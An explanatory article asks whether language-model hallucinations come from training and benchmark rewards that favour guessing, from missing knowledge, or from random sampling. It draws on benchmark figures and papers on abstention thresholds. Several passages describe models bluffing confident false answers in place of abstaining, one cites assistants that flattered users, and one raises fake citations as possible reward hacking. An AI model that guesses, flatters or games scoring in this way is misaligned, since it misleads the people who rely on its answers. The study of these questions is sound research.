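# Can Experiments Tell Whether Language Models Hallucinate Because of Reward, Missing Knowledge or Random Sampling?

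## Three explanations of confident false answers

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Some of that text is false, and the false parts usually read just like the true ones. Researchers call such statements hallucinations, which OpenAI's explainer *Why language models hallucinate* defines as plausible but false statements that language models generate. An invented date is a hallucination when the model presents it as fact, but not when it appears in a short story the user asked for.

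*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. In May 2025, the researchers, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. DeepSeek-V3 is an open-source model with about 600 billion parameters. The request ended, "If you know, just respond with DD-MM." The model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

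People explain answers like these in three ways. On the reward account, the model guesses because its training, or the tests its developers used to choose it, favoured guessing over saying "I don't know". On the knowledge-gap account, the model never learned the birthday, because the date was missing from its training text or too rare there, or because training failed to store it. On the decoding-noise account, the model gave the right date the highest probability, but the software that turns its probabilities into text draws at random and drew a wrong date three times in a row.

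The differences between the three dates show that the model was sampling randomly, since a model that always gives its most probable answer should give the same date each time. But random sampling doesn't explain why all three dates were wrong, or why the model never answered "I don't know".

### How a model comes to give an answer

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict each token (a word or fragment of a word) in a huge collection of text from the tokens before it. The penalty at each step is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce that penalty. The result is a base model, which continues text. Given "Adam Kalai was born on", it will supply a date, because dates follow such phrases.

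All later training goes under the name of post-training. It usually mixes several methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example responses. There is no score and no reward here, only more prediction, on a better-chosen text.
- Preference training uses people's comparisons of responses, or another model's, and shifts the model towards whatever the raters liked.
- Reinforcement learning lets the model try a task, scores the attempt, and makes high-scoring behaviour more probable. Preference training often runs this way too, with a score that imitates the raters. For questions with a checkable answer, the score can simply be whether the answer was right.

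When a user then asks a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one, appends it and repeats. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how adventurous the pick is. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, a survey of the causes of hallucination, give the usual formula:

$$p_T(x) = \frac{p(x)^{1/T}}{\sum_y p(y)^{1/T}}$$

At temperature $T=1$, the software samples each token from the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the most likely tokens, and greedy decoding always picks the most likely one.

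Suppose, hypothetically, that a whole date is one token and the model gives the true birthday a probability of 40% and each of six wrong dates 10%. At $T=1$, the answer is wrong 60% of the time. At $T=0.5$, the formula squares each probability before rescaling, which raises the true date to about 73% and cuts the error rate to about 27%. Greedy decoding always gives the true date. But if a wrong date has the 40% and the true date has 10%, sampling at $T=1$ gives the true date 10% of the time, and greedy decoding never does. Lamba and colleagues similarly warn that greedy and low-temperature decoding can entrench an error, because a wrong but probable early token influences every token after it.

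The three misses in the birthday example fit ignorance better than bad luck in sampling, but they don't rule out bad luck. A model that assigned the true date a 40% probability would miss three times in a row about one time in five. A model with no information about the date, spreading its probability evenly over 365 dates, would do so 99% of the time.

### What would have to change

The three explanations place the cause of a confident false answer, such as a wrong birthday, at different stages: the training text or how well the model learned it, the scores used to train or select the model, or the random sampling of the answer. Each explanation implies that changing its proposed cause while holding everything else fixed would eliminate the false answer. Experiments can test that implication.

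In the decoding-noise account, random sampling causes the error. If so, switching the same model to greedy decoding will produce the true date on every attempt.

To test the knowledge-gap account, an experimenter adds documents that state the birthday to the pretraining text and leaves the rewards and the sampler unchanged. If the gap caused the error, the model gives the true date once it has learned it. How many documents that takes depends on why the fact was missing. If the birthday appeared on only one page, such as an obituary, the model may have seen it without learning it. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that facts seen only once put a lower bound on a base model's error rate. Models also get more common facts wrong. Academic work tends to leave traces on web pages, CVs and reference lists, yet when asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, ChatGPT, DeepSeek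 and Llama gave three different titles and three different years, all wrong, and two of them moved the degree from Carnegie Mellon to Harvard or MIT. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later, peer-reviewed version of the argument, suggests that models may invent references because a neural network stores titles less well than a plain database would. More copies of the fact might not fix that, but a better learner or a lookup tool might.

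An experiment can test the reward explanation by keeping the model's knowledge and the sampler fixed and changing the scoring so that a wrong answer scores lower than an abstention (any response that declines to answer). If the old scoring caused the error, the model will now say "I don't know" instead of "3 July". It still won't give the true birthday, because the new scoring doesn't provide that information.

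Some false answers would remain after all three changes. A model can learn a popular misconception from its training text and repeat it. Its design can also be poorly suited to the task. When DeepSeek-V3 was asked in ten separate trials how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 each time. Kalai and colleagues trace this partly to the model receiving the word in chunks such as D/EEP/SEE/K. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly answered 1. So ruling out two of the explanations would not prove the third. Lamba and colleagues also argue that hallucinations rarely come from a single mechanism, which makes working out how much each one contributes a separate problem.

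### Four things people call reward

The reward account is the least clearly defined of the three, because writers use "reward" for at least four processes. These happen at different times, and an experiment on one can easily miss the others.

In one version of the reward explanation, benchmarks select for guessing. Developers try many datasets, model designs and training methods, and keep those that score well on standard tests. Most of these tests give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues argue that model development in effect optimises for these scores throughout, even when no one trains a model on the tests themselves. They point to SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, on which OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. However, o4-mini answers almost every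 question and gets over three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors. A developer who chose by accuracy would still keep o4-mini. The remedy lies with the people who run and read leaderboards. It would work slowly, across generations of models, so this version is hard to test by retraining a single model.

Reinforcement learning on correctness can encourage guessing more directly. The model answers a training question several times, a grader gives 1 point for the right answer and 0 for anything else, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more common. A randomly guessed birthday earns the point about once in 365 tries, while "I don't know" never does. Vempala, one of the paper's co-authors, argues in the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that post-training which penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error destroys calibration, the match between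 how confident a model is and how often it is right. The obvious remedy is to change the rewards used in training. However, the binary grading of public tests does not establish whether a given developer uses such rewards in its own training runs.

Preference training can make a model sound more confident without anyone checking its facts. If raters prefer confident answers to hedged ones, the model will drift towards confidence whether or not it is right. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) describe an "alignment account" of hallucination along these lines in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*. However, they support it with evidence that raters prefer responses that agree with them, and that five deployed assistants systematically flattered users. Agreeing with a user is different from bluffing about a birthday, and a model could do one without the other. Kalai and colleagues cite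 contrary evidence from work in which preference-based methods reduced hallucinations, including common misconceptions. If the alignment account is right, removing the cause would require changing what raters prefer or the instructions they follow.

The last explanation is next-word prediction itself. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, a 2026 essay by Scott Alexander, compares the model to a pupil who fills in every blank on an exam because a blank never scores. He argues that pretraining rewards correct guesses and does not punish incorrect ones, so a model begins by hallucinating "100% of the time", and post-training then reduces the rate to one the company finds acceptable. Vempala claims that post-training has the opposite effect and makes the problem worse.

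This last version adds less to the knowledge-gap account than the word "reward" suggests. Suppose a training document states the birthday of someone the model has no information about. The best available prediction is an even spread over 365 dates, which gives a penalty $-\log p$ of $\ln 365 \approx 5.9$. Moving half of the probability to "I don't know" would halve the probability of every date and raise the penalty to about 6.6. So Alexander is right that prediction works against abstaining where the text goes on to state a fact. But the penalty falls towards zero for a model that has learned the date, so training favours knowledge far more than guessing. Wrong guesses also raise the penalty, because any probability given to wrong dates is taken from the true one.

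Supplying the missing fact would therefore remove the false birthday here, even with the training objective unchanged, which is the knowledge-gap counterfactual. Alexander more or less grants this when he says that the model is giving its real best guess and has nothing better to offer. By "100%" he presumably means that base models always give some answer when they lack the right one, since they seldom get a famous birthday wrong. Kalai and colleagues also say that next-word prediction rewards unwarranted guessing, so the ambiguity is present in the technical literature as well.

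Missing knowledge explains why the model cannot produce the right date, but not why it produces a date at all. It does that because people who write "was born on" nearly always go on to say when. Adding plenty of "I don't know" to the pretraining text may not break the habit, since Kalai and colleagues allow for such text in their analysis and still predict errors on facts with no pattern behind them.

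### Wrong instead of right, or wrong instead of "I don't know"

"Why did the model give a false birthday?" can mean either why it gave a false date rather than the true one, or why it gave a false date rather than "I don't know". Much of the apparent disagreement comes from answering one of these questions as if it were the other.

The knowledge-gap account mostly explains why a model fails to give the true answer. By itself it cannot explain why the model doesn't output "I don't know" instead, because lacking an answer doesn't prevent a model from abstaining. Kalai and colleagues give an example of this in arguing against the claim that hallucination is inevitable. They describe a system that answers from a database of questions and answers, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. This system would lack nearly all knowledge but would never hallucinate.

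The reward account, by contrast, explains why a model gives a date when it should abstain, but not why that date is 3 July. Its best-known proponents treat it as compatible with the knowledge-gap account. In both Kalai papers, unlearnable facts explain how hallucinations arise in pretraining, and the grading of tests explains why they persist afterwards.

Decoding noise usually means that sampling misses the true answer, as in the 40% example above. It can also produce a false answer when the model favours abstaining. Suppose a model gives "I don't know" 60% probability and spreads the other 40% over wrong dates. Greedy decoding would always abstain, but sampling at $T=1$ would give a false birthday 40% of the time.

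So all three explanations could be true of DeepSeek's answers at once: the model lacked the date, its training inclined it to answer anyway, and sampling made the answer different each time. Explanations compete only when they address the same contrast, as missing knowledge and random sampling do when the question is why the model gave a wrong date rather than the right one. A single wrong answer is weak evidence for choosing between those two, since both predict it.

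A rival to the reward account is that models fail to abstain because they have little or no internal sign of which answers they have learned and which they are making up. Without a clear enough sign, better scoring cannot teach a model to abstain on the right questions. It will push the model towards refusing everything or leave it guessing. The reward account therefore assumes that the model has some knowledge of what it knows, and experiments are needed to measure how much.

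### How often leading models hallucinated in late 2026

The two questions also help in reading current figures. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test of factual recall called AA-Omniscience, with questions from fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The hallucination rate it reports is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct, which includes wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. A rate of 10% therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer to one in ten of the questions it failed to get right, not to one in ten of all questions. The test questions are also hard, so the rate does not describe everyday use.

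When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, at 28%, less than a third of the rate for GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the revised question set of October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. The revision dropped questions that had become too easy, so the two sets of results are not strictly comparable, but the fall from 28% to 4% is so large that some of it probably reflects real improvement.

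A low rate does not require much knowledge. In September 2026, on the earlier question set, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters and is tiny by current standards. The most accurate model on the same list was Claude Fable 5.1, with 67% of its answers correct.

The October page also gives a net score, which appears to be the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If so, we can calculate how often two of the leading models are right and wrong. Claude Fable 5.1, at its highest setting, answers 68% correctly and has a net score of 46, so it is wrong on about 22% of all questions, or roughly two thirds of those it does not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so it is right on about 59% of questions and wrong on 5%, with abstentions and partial answers making up the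 rest. Claude Fable 5.1 gets more questions right but is also wrong more than four times as often. If Carbon had guessed whenever it abstained, some of those guesses would have been right, raising both its accuracy and its errors.

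## Scoring that favours guessing, and tests that state the penalty

Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher than Gemini 4 Carbon if wrong answers carry no penalty, but lower if each one loses a point. Kalai and colleagues based the best-known version of the reward account on reversals like this, first in their 2025 preprint and then in *Nature* in 2026. They argue that benchmarks select for guessing, and they support this with a proof about grading, a survey of benchmarks and an experiment on how scoring changes rankings. None of the three involved training a model, which limits what they can show about where the guessing came from.

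### Why a guess beats an abstention

The proof is short. Take one question and a finite set of plausible responses to it. A binary grader gives each response 0 or 1, gives every abstention 0, and gives at least one response 1. The test-taker knows all this but not which response earns the point. Write $q(r)$ for the probability, given whatever the test-taker believes, that response $r$ earns it. Since the only possible scores are 0 and 1, $q(r)$ is also the expected score of $r$. Every abstention has $q=0$. Some other response must earn the point, so

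$$\sum_{r\ \text{not an abstention}} q(r) \ge 1.$$

If a finite sum is at least 1, at least one of its terms is positive. So some answer has a positive expected score, and abstaining is never the best response.

The result holds regardless of how the test-taker works or how little it knows. Kalai and colleagues point out that it also covers models that can search the web, because the grading still favours a guess whenever the search doesn't yield a confident answer.

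The proof assumes that some answer earns the point. If a question has no right answer and the grader gives every response 0, inventing an answer scores the same as abstaining. The proof also describes the best policy for a test-taker that is trying to get the highest score and knows how the grading works. Whether a particular language model behaves like that test-taker has to be tested by experiment.

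### How many benchmarks give credit for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks featured on four public leaderboards in mid-2025 to see how common binary grading is. Nine give no credit for abstaining. These include the multiple-choice exams GPQA and MMLU-Pro; SWE-bench, where a model's software patch either passes the tests or fails; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions.

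The exception is WildBench, in which a language model rates responses to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Even there, "I don't know" might get only a 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a "fair" response containing factual errors can get a 5 or 6. Kalai and colleagues add that language models used as graders sometimes mark long, wrong answers as correct, which further rewards bluffing.

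Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and the researchers picked the four leaderboards for their influence. One of them, the Open LLM Leaderboard, stopped updating in 2025. Another, HELM Capabilities, draws on a collection of hundreds of tests. Some of these accept "I don't know" as the right answer, but the featured list leaves them out. So the count is decent evidence about the headline scores of 2025, but not about how much weight a given company put on those scores when it decided what to train or release.

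### The penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

The obvious fix is to take points away for errors. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of

$$p - L(1-p).$$

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, when $p(1+L) > L$, or

$$p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

The number $t$ is the correctness threshold. Binary grading is the case $L=0$, where the threshold is zero and any chance of being right justifies an answer. Here is what happens to a model that is 60% likely to be right:

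| Penalty $L$ | Correctness threshold $t$ | Expected score for answering at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 |

With the same knowledge, the model should answer in the first two cases and abstain in the last two. (The Kalai and colleagues preprint gives the penalty for $t=0.75$ as 2. This is a misprint for 3, since a penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds.)

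A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 point for a correct answer, $t$ points for abstaining and 0 for an error. At a threshold of $t = 0.75$, our answer with a 60% chance of being correct has an expected score of 0.6, while abstaining always scores 0.75. Kalai and colleagues used this version in their experiment because they thought it was easier to understand.

Penalising errors is an old idea, and some university entrance exams do it. Kalai and colleagues add that the test should state the penalty in the prompt, which they call an open rubric. With a closed rubric, the prompt contains only the question. Developers then face a trade-off, because a model that guesses often scores better if the hidden penalty is low, while a more cautious model scores better if it is high. If the prompt states the penalty, a single model could in principle do best at every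 setting, by guessing when wrong answers carry no penalty and holding back when the penalty is high.

### Four frontier models on SimpleQA

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, and GPT-4.1 graded the responses. (The instructions that accompany the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, list GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5. They report the same total cost to the cent, $2,778.56, so one of the two labels is probably a mistake.)

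They also tested a simple way of reducing hallucinations. The model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the system returns the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains. They wanted to find out which scoring rules would reward a developer for adopting this consistency check.

Each cell below gives the mean score without the check, then with it.

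| Model | Closed rubric, $L=0$ | Closed rubric, $L=1$ | Open rubric, $L=0$ | Open rubric, $L=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

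The first column is ordinary accuracy, and the check lowers it for every model. The second column, the score at $L=1$, is accuracy minus the error rate, so subtracting it from the first gives the error rate. For GPT-5, the check reduces wrong answers from 44% of questions to 14% and accuracy from 49% to 42%. Most users would probably accept the lower accuracy for fewer errors, but a developer who looked only at accuracy might remove the check.

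Under the open rubric, the check helps every model at every penalty, including zero. At zero, however, the prompt instructs the model never to abstain, so when the two answers disagree, the system picks the better one instead of withholding both. The small gains at zero therefore come from choosing between guesses and don't show that a method that abstains can score higher on accuracy.

At $L=1$, telling the models about the penalty improved all four unmitigated scores, from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4 but only from 0.43 to 0.46 for Gemini 3 Pro. Kalai and colleagues report that abstention increased with the threshold "in all cases but one".

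Without the consistency check, all four models still answered too often at penalties of 3 and 9. Their scores were negative, so they would have done better by abstaining on all 4,326 questions. A negative score means that the fraction of a model's answers that were right was below the threshold. The models were right on fewer than 75% of the questions they answered at $L=3$ and fewer than 90% at $L=9$, although the prompts told them to abstain below those levels.

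Other tests show a similar pattern. *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) tested six models on 12 existing benchmarks, using a different scoring rule that also gives credit for uncertainty. On half of the benchmarks, every model scored below zero.

Claude Opus 4.5 is the exception in the table. Its closed-rubric scores imply that it answered 37% of questions correctly and 30% incorrectly. It therefore left about a third unanswered, even though it had not been told of any penalty. Telling it to always guess raised its accuracy to 46%. Answering everything by default, the behaviour that the reward account sets out to explain, is evidently not universal among frontier models.

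### GPT-5-mini and o4-mini

The same SimpleQA procedure gives exact figures for the two OpenAI models that Kalai and colleagues use as their main illustration. With only the question in the prompt, o4-mini was right on 20.6% of questions, wrong on 76.8% and gave no answer to 2.6%. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0%, wrong on 20.8% and gave no answer to 63.2%. If a correct answer earns one point and no answer earns zero, GPT-5-mini scores higher whenever the penalty for an error is more than about 0.08 points.

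Kalai and colleagues then told both models that wrong answers carried no penalty and that they should guess. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and slightly overtook o4-mini in accuracy, 21.8% to 20.2%. So o4-mini's original lead in accuracy seems to have come from guessing more often rather than from having more knowledge.

GPT-5-mini seems to have abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. When it had to guess, it answered another 61.7% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 points. If its other answers stayed about the same, roughly 9% of the extra guesses were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave by choice. This is some evidence, at least for this model, against the view that models have no usable sign of which answers they know.

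However, the two models don't fit well with a simple version of the reward account. OpenAI released the newer one, GPT-5-mini, with lower default accuracy on SimpleQA than its predecessor, so it can't have been selecting on SimpleQA accuracy alone. Kalai and colleagues can reply that they are describing a pressure across the whole field, which a company can resist, but then we need to know how strong that pressure is.

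### Whether models obey the stated number

A model that abstains more when the prompt states a penalty might be comparing its confidence with the threshold, or it might just be responding to the mention of abstaining. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated these possibilities using the prompt wording from the *Nature* study.

The main test covered twelve checkpoints (versions saved at different stages of training) from four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, much smaller than the frontier systems. All used greedy decoding, so random sampling can't explain the results. Moon varied the threshold and, separately, added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain".

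At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 had little effect. Abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although a higher threshold should increase abstention.

Individual decisions were sometimes inconsistent too. If a model's confidence in an answer stays fixed, it should never decline a question at a low threshold and then answer it at a higher one. Moon found such reversals on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% for the worst checkpoint. Some reversals may not be mistakes, since the stated threshold might have changed the model's confidence, but the models don't seem to have followed the rule carefully.

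Abstention was already at 93% with the line and a threshold of 0.5, which left little room for it to rise. But Moon reports two results that this limit doesn't explain. Abstention didn't rise without the line either, when there was plenty of room. And four other models, whose abstention with the line stayed between 38% and 66%, increased it by at most 3.4 points as the threshold went up.

Small changes in wording had larger effects than the threshold did. At $t=0.75$, two paraphrases of the same rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. A line that allowed the model to abstain but stated no threshold produced a rate of 55%.

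Moon tested whether the models understood the rule but didn't know how likely they were to be right. The prompt showed a model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, gave the scoring rule, and asked whether to answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the twelve checkpoints averaged 0.037. Two of the four model families gave about as much weight to their own assessment as to the supplied probability, so the test didn't fully remove the effect of self-assessment. Still, lack of self-knowledge doesn't seem to be the whole problem. Qwen3-14B, a somewhat larger model, scored much higher, at 0.46, but its abstention rate on ordinary questions still changed by only 3.4 points between the lowest and highest thresholds.

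Results for larger models are mixed. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, described in Moon's review of earlier work, frontier models refused more multiple-choice questions as the stated penalty grew, but not in the way that would maximise their score. In RiskEval, a test by Wang and colleagues, models abstained at nearly the same rate whatever the penalty. Kumaran and colleagues found that large models abstained more at higher thresholds, but GPT-4o already abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%, when it should have answered almost any question for which it had a reasonable guess.

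*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examines one model, Gemma 3 27B, in more detail. The model's confidence predicted its errors well and affected whether it abstained, but had too little influence relative to the threshold in the prompt. A one-point increase in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point increase in the threshold.

With no threshold in the prompt, Gemma tended to abstain when its confidence fell below 38.6%. If we treat that confidence as a probability of being right, Gemma behaved as though a wrong answer carried a penalty of about 0.6 points. Binary grading has no such penalty, so the best cutoff under it would be zero. Gemma's default clearly differed from that policy, though one model is limited evidence.

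Together, these tests make it plausible that frontier models respond to the stakes, though imprecisely. The small open models in Moon's study responded mainly to being told they could abstain. More abstention after a prompt change is therefore weak evidence that a model is responding to the stakes at all.

### What the prompt can reveal about training

If the frontier models had followed every stated penalty perfectly, that would show they can abstain at the right times when asked to, but it wouldn't explain why they answer when the prompt doesn't ask them to abstain.

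Two models might both answer nearly every question by default, one because it went through reinforcement learning that did not penalise wrong answers, and the other because it had only supervised fine-tuning on example conversations in which the assistant always had an answer. Either could also learn to follow instructions in general, including an instruction to abstain below 75% confidence. Raising the stated penalty would then make both models abstain more often, so the experiment could not show whether the habit of answering came from reward or imitation.

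If a model instead ignored the penalty, a supporter of the reward account could say that training had made guessing too strong a habit for a prompt to overcome. The account is compatible with both results, so neither is good evidence for it.

Moon provides some evidence for the imitation case. Four of its twelve checkpoints had been through supervised fine-tuning but not the preference training that followed. Moon's averages imply that, with no scoring rule in the prompt, those four abstained on at most about 9% of questions. All twelve checkpoints were right on only 35% to 61% of questions when they had to answer, so the four must have been giving many wrong answers before any preference training. In these models, then, the habit of answering didn't need a separate stage of reward training. Reward could still have contributed indirectly, because the example conversations used for fine-tuning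 could have come from a model trained with rewards, or the developers could have chosen them because they raised benchmark scores.

The *Nature* experiment supports a narrower claim, and supports it well: someone who judges models by accuracy has a reason to reject the consistency check, and someone who judges them with an error penalty has a reason to keep it. Getting from there to the cause of hallucinations takes two further steps. Developers must actually have turned down methods like this because of accuracy scores, and the models they chose must guess more than the ones they would otherwise have chosen. Both are plausible, but Kalai and colleagues don't test either of them. (The papers' other main result, a lower bound on errors after pretraining, concerns missing knowledge and can't fill this gap.)

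Kalai and colleagues argue in the abstract of their preprint that language models hallucinate because training and evaluation reward guessing. They are more careful in the explainer that OpenAI published a day later, where they write that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but that most of them encourage guessing. The two statements are compatible if evaluations influence models through developers' decisions. In that case, though, how a test scores guesses is at best indirect evidence about why a model makes them.

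*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) objects that Kalai and colleagues name both lack of ability and bad incentives as contributors but don't separate the two empirically. It presents its experiments as a complement to their argument, not a correction. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. A model may be about equally unable to retrieve an answer in both cases, but what counts as an honest response differs.

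Tests that state the penalty also differ from the situations they are meant to explain. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that closed rubrics are closer to real use, because people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. To find out whether reward led a model to give someone a false birthday, experimenters would have to change the penalty in training, as some work with reinforcement learning does, and then ask for the birthday without mentioning scores.

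## Tests that change how answers are sampled

Researchers have to retrain a model to find out whether different rewards would stop it from guessing. Testing whether random sampling causes hallucinations is much easier, because they only have to ask the same model the same questions again with greedy decoding.

Before each token, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model turns these scores into probabilities with the softmax function. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

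$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

This is equivalent to the earlier formula, which raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales. No temperature changes the order of the tokens. If a wrong token leads at $T=1$, it leads at every temperature, and greedy decoding picks it every time. (A temperature of exactly 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software usually treats that setting as greedy decoding.)

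### Which errors greedy decoding removes

Suppose someone was born in June and the model has to name the month with a single token. It gives June a probability of 0.5, July 0.3 and May 0.2. At $T=1$ it is wrong half the time. At $T=0.5$ the formula squares the probabilities to 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38. June's share is then 0.25/0.38, or about 66%, and the error rate falls to about 34%. Greedy decoding always picks June.

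Now suppose the model gives June 0.3, July 0.4 and May 0.3. The squares are 0.09, 0.16 and 0.09, so lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces June's share to about 26%. Greedy decoding always gives July.

| Month the model favours | Error at $T=2$ | Error at $T=1$ | Error at $T=0.5$ | Error with greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June (true) | 58% | 50% | 34% | 0% |
| July (false) | 68% | 70% | 74% | 100% |

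When the correct month is June, random sampling explains a model's errors only if the model favours June. A model that favours July gets the month right only when random sampling happens to pick June.

This also means that a test has to track individual questions. If three eighths of the questions in a set look like the June row and five eighths like the July row, the overall error rate is 62.5% both at $T=1$ and with greedy decoding, because greedy decoding adds as many errors as it removes. Someone who looked only at the overall rate would conclude that sampling made no difference, although it caused 30% of the errors at $T=1$.

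Greedy decoding can also produce a wrong answer when the model puts most of its probability on the right one, because that probability can be split between different wordings. For example, if the correct answer is June, a model might start its answer with "June" 35% of the time, with "In" (always followed by "June") 25% of the time, and with "July" 40% of the time. Greedy decoding would answer July, even though June has 60% of the probability. Researchers should therefore also sample many answers and check which meaning comes up most often.

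### Measured effects of temperature

In *The Alignment Paradox*, a September 2026 preprint, Huang, Li and colleagues took 1,000 wrong answers that two models gave with high confidence under greedy decoding. High confidence meant that the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities was at least 0.95. The questions came from TriviaQA and from PopQA, whose questions cover people, places and works of varying fame. For each question, the researchers drew ten new answers at several temperatures. The table shows how often the same wrong answer persisted and how often sampling produced the correct one.

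| Temperature | Mistral-7B-Instruct: same error | Mistral-7B-Instruct: correct | Qwen3-8B: same error | Qwen3-8B: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.2% | 1.2% | 96.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.6% | 3.8% | 86.8% | 2.6% |
| 0.7 | 68.4% | 7.1% | 72.3% | 5.9% |
| 1.0 | 44.1% | 12.4% | 49.5% | 10.8% |

These models behave like the model that favours July. Random sampling can't have caused their errors, because they made them without it, and adding randomness occasionally produces the correct answer.

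The exact figures from Huang and colleagues call for some caution. They report only 53% and 58% agreement with the top answer at $T=1$. If agreement means the share of matching samples, this is hard to reconcile with the confidence they required, because a four-token answer with an average token probability of 0.95 has an overall probability of about 0.81 and should be sampled about four times in five. Their preprint also has one table in which post-training lowers Mistral-7B's accuracy and another in which it raises it.

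Temperature made almost no difference to overall accuracy in *MemoReason* (2026), which tests how memorised facts affect a model's reasoning about a supplied text. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct correctly answered 69.67% of the questions about real facts at temperature 0 and 69.42% at 0.5, averaged over three runs. The difference is far smaller than the statistical uncertainty. However, gains on some questions could have offset losses on others, and the model had less need to recall facts because it could read about the subject in the supplied text.

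Researchers can also use supplied documents to test whether a model gives a false answer or abstains. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) generated documents from a database of invented facts and asked 35 open-weight models about them, including questions about people or details that the documents never mention. Any specific answer to a question about a nonexistent person is a fabrication. With documents of about 32,000 tokens and the temperature at 0, so that no token was drawn at random, DeepSeek V3 fabricated answers to about 29% of these trap questions, Qwen3 235B-A22B to about 23% and GLM 4.5 to under 2%.

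Roig, of Kamiwaza AI, ran each model eight times at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. Temperature 0 gave the lowest fabrication rate in 42 of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, or 47%. This suggests a modest advantage for temperature 0, which would have the lowest rate about a quarter of the time if temperature had no effect. Roig concludes instead that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucinations for most models, but that conclusion rests on comparing zero with the best of the three other settings. Roig's data also show that, with long documents, some models fell into endless repetition much more often at temperature 0 than at 1.

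Random sampling can cause a model to get questions wrong that it would otherwise answer correctly. Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, tested five models on three datasets, with no documents to consult. For each model and dataset, they selected 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly at temperature 0, then asked each question ten times at every temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 in steps of 0.2. Accuracy fell as the temperature rose for every model and dataset. The small Llama models lost more than 60% of their accuracy in some cases, while GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-14B lost less.

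Sampling caused all of those losses, because greedy decoding had given the right answer. But the largest losses occurred at temperatures well above the usual range, and Fastowski and colleagues left out questions that the models got wrong at temperature 0. Huang and colleagues instead kept only wrong answers. With these selections, neither study can show what fraction of a model's ordinary false answers greedy decoding would correct.

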